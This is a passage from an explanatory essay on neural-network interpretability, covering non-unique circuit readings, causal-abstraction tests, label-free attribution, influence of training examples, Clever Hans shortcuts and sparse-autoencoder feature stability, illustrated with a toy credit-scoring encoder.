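To find out how the network computed XOR, Méloux and colleagues first tested the possible sub-networks and found 85 circuits, meaning sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. For each circuit, they then tried to assign every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the neuron's activation always matched the gate's value, given the gates assigned to earlier neurons. On average, about 536 assignments worked per circuit, for a total of 45,543 readings.

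They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network where its steps might be carried out. To test a candidate with an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on files A and B, then copies into A's run the activations from B's run that supposedly hold one step of the algorithm, such as "both registers record a debt". The algorithm predicts what the output for A should become if only that step took its value from B. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network's output matches this prediction. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

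Some of these counts make the problem look worse than it is. Two circuits that differ by one dispensable neuron count as two, though most people wouldn't call them rival explanations. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from a small amount of noise the researchers added, so the tests had few ways to tell readings apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of readings fell, but with no clear further drop beyond four gates. The central finding doesn't depend on these counts, however, because two different algorithms each passed a causal test perfectly in the same network.

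In these experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The steps of an explanation were assumed to be logic gates. The denser circuits were skipped because there were too many to check, so the circuit figures are undercounts.

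Exhaustive search is impossible on much larger networks, but Méloux and colleagues partially searched one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. They accept that language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. That seems fair, although a result from a small network can't establish that the problem persists in larger ones.

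### A matching test that any network can pass

The interchange test comes from a theory called causal abstraction, which defines precisely when a simple algorithm correctly summarizes a complicated system. Roughly, intervening on a step of the algorithm must have the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory for neural networks, presents it as a common language for the field, and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

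The steps of an algorithm rarely occupy separate neurons, so researchers first pass a layer's activations through a reversible function called an alignment map, make the swap in the new coordinates, and then convert back. The 45-degree rotation is an alignment map that gives income its own coordinate. Most published work allows only linear maps like this one, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without the restriction to linear maps.

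They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to host the algorithm's steps.
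5. The network gets the task right.

The swaps in the theorem use only values that some input could produce, which is also how researchers run the test in practice.

The result relies heavily on the second assumption, that the activations always reveal the input. The toy encoder satisfies it, since x = (1, 1) can be recovered from h = (2, 1). Under this assumption, a flexible enough map can work out the input, calculate whatever step the algorithm calls for and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map converts the altered coordinates back into activations that produce the required output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map itself has then carried out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network.

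Such a map might exist in theory but be impossible to learn, so the researchers trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. One test used language models from the Pythia family and sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one internal step, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. Only the two largest models tested had learned the task, but the algorithm could be matched perfectly even to models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

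A second task was to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs contained equal items or both contained unequal items. In this task, a small network with random weights reached over 80 per cent. For a trained network, linear maps had suggested that the relevant information became harder to manipulate in the third layer, as earlier research had found. That pattern disappeared with nonlinear maps.

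One candidate algorithm for the equality task did not match the network. It copied the first item and worked out the rest in a single step, and it stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were too small. On the task with names, a map trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with different ones. Testing a match on material that the map was not trained on can therefore be informative.

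The paper's random, untrained networks get a perfect score on the interchange test when the map is powerful enough, so a perfect score with such a map is no evidence that a network uses the algorithm. With such a map, the test can't provide the check that direct interpretation requires.

### Two published answers to one question

Researchers have already reached conflicting readings outside experiments designed to produce them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe one case in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Two teams studied how small networks learn to combine members of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members, such as the turns and flips of a square. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one mechanism in 2023, and Stander and colleagues proposed another in 2024 that contradicted it. Both papers passed peer review and seemed credible,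 but their results were not comparable because the teams had used different experimental methods. In 2025 Wu and colleagues brought the two accounts into a single framework and found each of them partly right.

This case shows that reviewers can approve two incompatible accounts of a very small network without noticing the problem, and that it may take a third study to find it. It doesn't prove that networks have no single correct reading, because further work resolved the conflict, which couldn't have happened if the two accounts had fit all possible evidence equally well.

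Lan and colleagues explain how easily this can happen with activation patching, a common method in which a researcher copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on an altered prompt. The altered prompt can push the network into states it would never normally reach. Switching the measure from probabilities to the raw scores behind them can also change which components appear most important. A bank's expert and an applicant's expert could make different choices in good faith.

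### The argument from translation

Demichelis reaches a more sweeping conclusion from philosophy. He starts with a thought experiment by Willard Van Orman Quine, in which a linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language who points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word might mean the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or the animal in that particular position, and the pointing doesn't settle which. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point with an invented word. If someone points at a pencil and says "tove", the word could mean "pencil", "round", "wood" or "hard". Wittgenstein also argued that we learn the meanings of words from their use, in what he called language games, rather than by learning rules for applying them. Any such rule would need another rule to interpret it, and so on without end.

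Demichelis thinks training a network is much like pointing, because engineers show it examples without ever giving it a rule for "cat" or "wolf". In his view, there is therefore no such rule inside the network to find. He concludes that the hope of completely explaining these systems is "undoubtedly in vain", and that we can have only partial and broad interpretations. He therefore prefers the word "interpretability" and keeps "explainability" for accounts with no ambiguity.

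Mathematical results support part of Quine's argument about translation, in which a linguist who has only speech and gestures to go on cannot settle what the word "gavagai" means. Locatello and colleagues proved that a learner faces a similar problem, because two different sets of factors fit everything it will ever observe. Méloux and colleagues found many readings even though they had access that Quine's linguist lacked, since they could inspect every weight, alter any activation and replay the same input repeatedly.

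A trained network does follow a rule, in the ordinary sense that its weights are an exact procedure for getting from input to output. Demichelis accepts this, and says that we could see all the calculations and still not comprehend them. His argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than he wants, that there may be no short rule in words for when the network treats something as a cat. This is an obstacle to naming internal states, but less of an obstacle to claims about which changes inside a network affect its output.

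He does extend the argument to those claims, writing that it no longer makes sense to ask why a neuron gives a certain result and what influence it has on a decision. This seems wrong. In the toy lender, setting h2 to zero moves the score from 1 to 2, which answers a question about influence. The toy also has a complete and unambiguous explanation, which is that the score equals income. A two-unit linear model is about the easiest case there is, and large networks may have no comparable summary. But someone would have to establish that about large networks, because it doesn't follow from how people learn words.

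Testing can also resolve some ambiguities. Demichelis mentions an image classifier that confused wolves with snow because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. He treats this as a case of inscrutable reference, but an engineer can show the classifier a wolf on grass and an empty snowfield to learn which one it responds to. Finer ambiguities might remain, as Quine would insist, but the test would settle the one that caused the errors. Despite his thesis, Demichelis himself calls interpretation useful and says that a liberal society must attempt it.

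### Living with several readings

The least demanding response researchers have suggested is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An explanation of a network could similarly be justified by its usefulness in predicting or controlling what the network does. This standard is reasonable for an engineer, but less suitable for a lender that must describe the procedure it "actually applied" when refusing a loan, because the lender could pick whichever successful reading made the refusal look best.

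A stricter response is to limit the allowed maps, usually to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover that case, and their experiments give some reason to prefer linear maps. In the largest language model they tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and they improved roughly as the model got better at the task. The eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout, including before training began. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may have been performing part of the task themselves.

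Restricting the map to linear ones also assumes that the network stores concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss those. Researchers can't easily check the assumption with tools that rely on it. The paper advises deciding case by case, which would give a court little guidance. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one reading. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out.

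Another option is to report only what all the valid readings share. In the toy lender, under every rotation, the score is 1, the contributions add up to 1 and only income affects the result. How much each unit contributed depends on the rotation, so a careful report would leave out those amounts, which the applicant didn't want to know anyway.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the choice of what to study, whether single neurons, circuits or patterns across many units, as a hypothesis, and then looking for what stays the same when conditions change. It cites work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. In other work, separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features but similar overall subspaces.

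This approach has two difficulties. The shared part may be very small, and for the XOR network it might be little more than the fact that the network computes XOR, which was known at the start. Also, Hu and colleagues mostly describe stability across different networks or training runs. An applicant's refusal came from one particular network, and a mechanism common to most networks of its kind might not be the one that produced it.

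The last response is to treat interpretation as statistical inference. Lan and colleagues attribute this proposal to another 2025 paper by Méloux and co-authors, who observed that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of spurious patterns. On this view, a researcher who proposes a mechanism should state how uncertain she is and test her explanation against explicit alternatives. She might repeat the analysis on fresh samples of data and with other measures, and check whether it finds the same mechanism in a network with random weights. That last check would have exposed the problem with the perfect scores in Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

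This would make disagreements between experts easier to examine, and it takes few resources compared with training a model. But it can only compare the explanations that someone thought to include. When two readings agree on every input and every permitted intervention, more data won't distinguish them, so the researcher would have to report both.

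## Experiments that trace representations back to inputs and training examples

The inputs to an encoder, such as "overdrafts" and "income", mean the same thing however the representation is rotated, but the axes of the representation may have no settled meaning. Attribution methods therefore score the inputs instead of naming the axes. Related methods score the training examples, so a lender could tell an applicant which past customers her representation resembles or depends on.

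### Scoring inputs without a label

Attribution needs a single number to explain, and an encoder outputs many. Crabbé and van der Schaar get one from the encoder itself. They hold fixed the representation f(x) of the input they want to explain, feed the encoder a varied input x̃, and take the inner product of the two representations (multiply them entry by entry and add up the products):

g_x(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩

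This number takes the place of the missing label. An ordinary attribution method can now explain g_x as if it were a named output such as "risk of default", and the label-free score of input i is

b_i(f, x) = a_i(g_x, x)

The method has to be linear, meaning that its scores for the sum of two functions equal the sum of its scores for each. Most popular methods meet this requirement. The inner product also weights each unit sensibly, since a unit with zero activation adds nothing and a strongly active one counts for more.

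Many attribution methods have a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output, minus a constant baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the label-free scores then add up to the squared length of the representation, again minus a baseline:

Σ b_i(f, x) = ‖f(x)‖² − b_0

The baseline depends on the method. For Integrated Gradients, for example, it is the value of g_x at a reference input. The method moves in a straight line from that reference input to the real one and adds up how sensitive g_x is to each input feature along the way.

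In the toy lender, the applicant x = (1, 1) has the representation h = (2, 1), so

g_x(x̃) = 2(x̃1 + x̃2) + 1·x̃1 = 3x̃1 + 2x̃2

If the reference is the average applicant, whose inputs are both zero, the baseline is zero, overdrafts receive a score of 3 and income receives a score of 2. The scores add up to 5, which is 2² + 1².

The calculation is correct, and rotating the representation wouldn't change it. But the lender's score equals x2, so overdrafts had no effect on it. If the lender told the applicant that overdrafts mattered most, it would be misdescribing the decision, even though the statement is accurate for the representation. A lender that has the scorer can avoid this mistake by attributing h1 − h2 directly, which gives overdrafts 0 and income 1. A supplier that sells only the encoder can't do this, because it doesn't know how its customers' scorers use the representation.

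The label-free scores can also change when the decision stays the same. If the encoder doubled h2 and the scorer halved the corresponding weight, every applicant would get the same result, but the label-free scores would become 6 and 2. If the encoder were unchanged but the reference were someone with the same overdrafts and an average income, the scores would be 0 and 2. An interested party therefore has some room to choose the version it prefers.

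Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their scores on three encoders, for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring inputs with a neutral value and measured how far the representation moved. It moved sharply at first, then more slowly, and much further than when they replaced inputs at random. Integrated Gradients did best on all three encoders. The scores therefore identify inputs that the representation depends on. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and some of the movement could occur because a digit with its key pixels blanked out may be unlike anything in the training data.

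*MEDALLION* (2026) extends attribution to techniques such as t-SNE and UMAP, which arrange data points on a low-dimensional map but don't supply a formula for placing new ones. It trains a neural encoder to reproduce the map and then applies attribution to that encoder. A flexible enough encoder can put every training point exactly where the original technique did. But as with Craven and Shavlik's decision tree, the explanation describes a copy of the original, and two functions that agree on every training point can depend on the inputs in different ways.

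### Tracing a representation to training examples

An applicant might prefer to hear about people than about variables. One way to choose the people is to ask how the network would differ if a particular customer had been missing from the training data. Retraining it once per customer would cost far too much, so influence functions estimate the effect on the loss for a test input x from the finished network:

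(1/N) · ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xⁿ)

N is the number of training examples, and xⁿ is the one to remove. Each ∇L lists how the loss on an example changes with a small change in each weight, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the final weights. Roughly, the result is large and positive when training on xⁿ moved the weights in a direction that also lowers the loss on x. For an autoencoder, Crabbé and van der Schaar use the reconstruction error as the loss and consider only the encoder's weights, since engineers discard the decoder.

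The method fails for contrastive training because it requires each example to have its own term in the loss that can be deleted. In a contrastive loss, a customer's history is the true match in one comparison and a false match in the comparisons for everyone else in the same batch, so deleting that history changes all of their terms too. In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar saw no obvious way around this.

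They recommend methods that ignore the loss and compare representations instead. The simplest method finds the training examples whose representations are nearest to the new one. Another, SimplEx, rebuilds the new representation as a weighted average of training representations. In the toy lender, the applicant's representation, (2, 1), is halfway between (3, 1) and (1, 1), which belong to two customers with the same overdrafts as the applicant. One has an income two standard deviations above average, and the other has an average income.

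Such methods work for contrastive encoders. Crabbé and van der Schaar checked whether the top-ranked training examples belonged to the same class as the test example, using class labels that had played no part in training, and these methods usually beat the loss-based ones. The check shows that the chosen examples are relevant, but it doesn't show that the network would have represented the new input differently without them. A lender could use this evidence to tell a person which customers they resemble, but not to say that those customers are the reason the system represents the person as it does.

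Researchers have since found partial ways around the problem with contrastive losses. *TRAK* (2023) applies attribution to CLIP, a widely used model that learns by matching images with captions. It treats the training task as two classification problems, choosing the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption, which provides an output to trace back to training examples. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) separately estimates an example's effect as a match and its effect as a decoy in other comparisons. The first is easy to isolate, and for the second the method uses a first-order approximation of how the loss would change if the example's contribution to those comparisons shrank to zero.

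Harilal, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, measure influence without using the training loss. Their score is how much an image's presence in the training data affects the match between its own representation and that of a slightly altered copy. The scores were very stable, with correlations above 0.96 between separate training runs for three training methods. With the BYOL training method, the five least influential car images were all duplicates of the same car, which makes sense because removing one of several duplicates should change little. But the score covers only an example's influence on itself. The applicant would want to know its influence on other inputs, which Harilal and colleagues leave to future work. They also warn that influence functions in neural networks can differ significantly from the effect of retraining.

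*Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) approximates the trained network with a kernel, a function that measures how similarly the network represents two inputs. It then calculates how strongly each of a chosen set of training examples shaped the space of representations, and traces a new input back to the most influential ones. The trace's reliability depends on how closely the kernel matches the network.

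### Different training tasks, different explanations

A bank can pretrain an encoder on the same records in several ways, and the choice affects the explanation. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained three autoencoders on handwritten digits, one to copy the image, one to remove noise and one to fill in missing parts. They also trained a classifier with labels, then compared all four networks.

Between pairs of networks, the input scores had correlations of 0.31 to 0.44. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that the places where two people look in a picture correlate about as well. The scores for training examples had much lower correlations, from 0.06 to 0.12. The classifier's input scores were no more unusual than the other networks'. Its example scores had the lowest correlations, 0.06 or 0.07, probably because it had learned to group images by their labels.

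These averages don't separate the effect of the task from ordinary variation between training runs. Still, they make explanations by example look fragile. If a bank switched its encoder's training task from filling in hidden payments to removing noise, it might give the same customer an almost unrelated list of comparable people, and each list could be correct for the encoder that produced it.

### Why maps of single units were hard to read

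The label-free score combines all the units, which would lose information if each unit had its own meaning, as units in disentangled representations are meant to. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore trained 120 disentangled autoencoders on each of two sets of images, at increasing levels of pressure to disentangle. They mapped which pixels affected each unit and picked out the networks whose units had the least similar maps.

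Even those maps were hard to interpret. One unit responded to an image but not to a very similar one. Another depended on the inside of a square in one picture and only on its edges in another. Several units often depended on the same region. Increasing the pressure to disentangle didn't reliably help. As the pressure increased, the maps became slightly less alike on the digits (a rank correlation of −0.15 between pressure and similarity) but more alike on simple shapes (+0.43).

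Crabbé and van der Schaar have a good explanation for this. A network can infer both a shape's position and its size from the shape's edges, so one unit could encode only position and another only size, and both could still have the same map. Knowing which part of the input a unit used is often not enough to determine what information it extracted.

In *CEIR*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2023) prompt GPT-4 for a list of visual concepts, use CLIP to guide a layer that scores each image on every concept, and train an autoencoder on those scores. The label-free method can then attribute the autoencoder's representation to named concepts instead of pixels. These explanations are easier to read, but only because GPT-4 supplied the names. CEIR also builds a new representation from the concept scores, so it can't explain an encoder that is already in use.

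### Explaining why two inputs look alike

People often want to explain the similarity between representations because later systems depend on it. Similarity is harder to attribute than a score for one input, because an inner product multiplies features of one input by features of the other and so naturally splits into contributions from pairs of features. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) makes this point about captions and pictures. Ordinary attribution can highlight parts of the caption or parts of the picture, but it can't connect a phrase with the region it matches.

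BiLRP provides the connections. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from an output and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed it, according to how much each contributed. BiLRP runs LRP once for every unit k in the representation, for both inputs, and multiplies the results:

R_ij = Σ_k c_ik(x) · c_jk(x′)

Here c_ik(x) is the share of unit k that LRP assigns to feature i of the input x, and R_ij is how much feature i of x and feature j of x′ together add to the similarity.

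An earlier customer had the same overdrafts as the toy applicant but an average income, x′ = (1, 0). His representation is (1, 1), and its similarity to hers is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. The pair "her overdrafts, his overdrafts" contributes 2, one through each unit. The remaining 1 comes from "her income, his overdrafts", because the encoder adds the two inputs in h1. A good income and a history of overdrafts are therefore partly alike in the encoder's representation. Scoring one customer's inputs at a time would not show this overlap.

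Two images have a huge number of pixel pairs, so researchers sum the pair scores over pairs of patches and leave out those near zero. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) uses a gradient-based version to compare sentences. Its pair scores add up to the similarity, except for a small, measurable numerical error. In one example, the similarity was 0.82 and the error was about 0.001. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the same approach to match words with image patches in CLIP-type models.

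### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) uses BiLRP and related methods to look for the same fault in models trained without labels.

A classifier trained on the representations of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6 per cent accuracy, weighting both classes equally. But when applied to pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, BiLRP attributed much of their similarity to text printed on the images and not to the lungs.

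The classifier had a serious weakness that the accuracy figure did not show. It made no mistakes on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but in the other, more varied collection, from GitHub, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 healthy cases (40 per cent). With so few images, the true rate could be quite different. The encoder may also not be the only cause. Every COVID-positive image came from GitHub, and most of the negative images used in training came from the NIH, so telling the two sources apart helped the classifier match the labels. An encoder that made printed text prominent would have made this easier.

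The evidence is better for ordinary photographs, where Kauffmann and colleagues changed the test images and measured the effect on accuracy. BiLRP had shown that CLIP's similarity score for two garbage trucks depended partly on a text logo in the corner. For fish, CLIP relied on the faces of the people holding them, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models trained to match altered copies of the same image, relied on the people's bodies. The researchers then added a logo to every truck and, separately, tested the fish classifiers only on pictures with people in them. Accuracy in per cent was as follows.

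| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, people present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy and hardly affected the other networks, as the BiLRP results had suggested. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text almost eliminated the drop, with accuracy at 85.2 per cent on the original trucks and 85.0 per cent with the logo, which is good evidence that those parts mattered. The fish result is less clear for CLIP, because its accuracy fell by 2.7 points, only slightly more than the 2.0 points lost by the network trained with labels.

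Kauffmann and colleagues think these faults come more from how the models learn than from the data. Text and faces help CLIP match images with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train on random crops, and a person in the middle of a picture is often enough for them to match two crops of it.

Their last example, a detector of manufacturing defects, is not a neural network. It compares a photograph with pictures of flawless products and raises an alarm if even the nearest ones are too different. Attribution showed that it responded to the defects but also to fine-grained detail all over the image. To test whether this mattered, the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail away. The detector then missed 26 per cent of defects, up from 4 per cent. When they blurred the images before giving them to the detector, the resizing method barely affected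 its overall performance.

The journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), calls such effects widespread. They may be, but the experiments cover only a handful of image models. They can't establish how common the fault is among encoders of bank records, though they give lenders a reason to look for it. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, published by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, notes that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP and describes such shared models as a single point of failure. If several lenders bought the same encoder, they could all inherit the same flaw, and it might not show up in any lender's accuracy figures.

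### From similarity to a decision

A similarity is not yet a decision, but for a linear scorer there is an exact connection. Kauffmann and colleagues use it to link the encoder's faults to the COVID classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of similarities between the new image and the training images, plus a constant:

score(x) = Σ α_i · ⟨f(x), f(x_i)⟩ + θ

The toy lender's scorer can take the same form. Suppose customer A had the same record as the applicant, and so has the same representation, (2, 1). Customer B is the earlier customer with an average income, whose representation is (1, 1). The scorer's weights (1, −1) equal 2·(2, 1) − 3·(1, 1), so the applicant's score is twice her similarity to A minus three times her similarity to B, or 2·5 − 3·3 = 1.

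Attribution splits her similarity to A into 3 for overdrafts and 2 for income, and her similarity to B into 2 and 1. Applying the scorer's weights of 2 for A and −3 for B gives 2·3 − 3·2 = 0 for overdrafts and 2·2 − 3·1 = 1 for income. Overdrafts contribute most to both similarities, but they cancel in the score. The label-free attribution scores lead to the right answer only when combined using these weights. The cancellation is this simple only because the toy model is linear.

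Accurately attributing the score to its inputs would help considerably in naming the factors that Regulation B requires. It wouldn't show whether an encoder had inferred illness from pharmacy payments or had only registered the amount spent. Finding that out requires examining the activations between the inputs and the score.

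## Experiments that split internal activity into features

The simplest way to look for an inferred illness inside an encoder, checking what activates each unit, rarely works because units are often polysemantic, meaning that a single unit responds to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) instead takes the feature as the basic unit of meaning. A feature is an interpretable property that corresponds to a direction in activation space, and a direction can involve many units.

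### More features than units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose an encoder has only two units but has to register three facts about a customer's spending. It can give each fact its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

- pharmacy payments: (1, 0)
- gambling: (−0.5, 0.87)
- foreign travel: (−0.5, −0.87)

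The first unit changes with all three facts, so no single name fits it. The values of the two units together still distinguish a gambler from a traveller and from someone who only visits pharmacies.

Superposition makes features interfere with one another. The three directions add up to zero, so a customer with all three habits has the same representation, (0, 0), as a customer with none. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active for any one input. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that superposition can also make older tools give misleading results when they are applied directly to raw activations.

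### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, which they train on activations h recorded from the finished network. In the standard form, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out, the encoder and decoder are

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here z lists how active each feature is, and σ is a function that sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. A common loss is

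‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ z_i

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. The middle layer is much wider than h, unlike in an ordinary autoencoder, so the second term is needed to stop the network from just copying its input.

The customer with pharmacy payments has h = (1, 0). If the encoder's weights are the three directions above, with no constants, the weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so z = (1, 0, 0). The decoder returns (1, 0), which reconstructs h exactly with one active feature, and that feature responds only to pharmacies.

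For a customer who also gambles, h = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives z = (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right two features at half their true strength, and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43). The penalty makes the encoder understate features even more. With λ = 0.1, the first customer's loss is 0.1, but lowering her pharmacy feature to 0.95 would reduce it to 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

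In practice, dictionaries also leave part of the activation unexplained. *From What to How* (2025), which applies the method to CLIP, writes the activation as the sum of its features plus an explicit error term. Any information in the error term has no corresponding feature, so it goes unnamed.

### Large dictionaries and how features get names

Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, but the features it produces are numbered and have no names. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how Anthropic made the method prominent. Its researchers extracted features from simpler models in 2023 and from Claude 3.0 Sonnet, a large model already in production, in 2024. Their largest set had about 34 million features, all from the middle of the model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to transit infrastructure. When the researchers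 raised the transit feature to five times its maximum, the model's advice for reaching a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Anthropic thought the set was orders of magnitude short of complete.

People can't inspect 34 million features, so a second language model describes each feature from samples of text on which it is active. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other samples. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Because the description comes from a second model, it can only be as precise as that model's vocabulary. If a feature in a payment encoder tracked a pattern that people have no word for, it would probably get the nearest available word.

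The name also describes only what activates the feature. Ronge and colleagues note that this is independent of whether the feature influences what the model does. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention a second kind of description, which predicts what a feature contributes to the model's output, but the two descriptions may disagree. Even networks with random weights can yield plausible names, so good scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

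Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but the steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength of the edit and the context. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart. They worked on a smaller model than Anthropic's and had to assume that the two models behave alike.

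### Two training runs, two dictionaries

The penalty on active features rules out some of the rotations that made the toy lender's axes ambiguous, because most rotations would spread one feature over several. But it doesn't rule out every alternative. According to *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained on physics equations, infinitely many dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity.

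In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and paired up the features of the two dictionaries. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. By that standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary appeared in no other.

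Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some could be described accurately. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Two experts who each trained a dictionary on the same lender's encoder could therefore disagree about whether the encoder has a feature for illness, even if both did the work properly.

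The amount of disagreement depends heavily on the design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training and with the penalty shown above, and less with larger dictionaries and with TopK. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. In the same study, stable features could be predicted fairly well from statistics of a single run, which would save an auditor from doing many runs.

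Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This isn't directly comparable with the figures of 42 and 30 per cent, because the model was different and features were matched only by their decoder directions. The spread is more informative than the average. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

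The unstable features seem to matter less to the model. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for their rarity, the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Deleting the unstable features still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. This is reassuring about language in general but less so about individual people, because an average over all tokens gives little weight to rare events, such as a rare illness that an applicant might want to ask about.

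Unstable features also lay in a region of the activation space that recurred from run to run, although the axes within it differed. Part of the instability is therefore the rotation problem again, confined to a smaller space. *PhysSAE* reports a similar result. Individual features matched poorly across dictionaries, with an average similarity of about 0.35, while a measure of how causal effects were localised stayed stable across separately trained networks. Expert testimony about a region might therefore be better supported than testimony about a single feature.

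### When a feature is silent but the information is there

A feature that recurs in every run can still fail to activate on some inputs it seems to cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track a word's first letter, because the right answer is always known. They found two problems.

Splitting is the milder problem. One dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 had separate features for words starting with a small "l" and words starting with a capital "L". Anyone looking for a general "starts with L" feature has to find both, but each is still easy to recognise.

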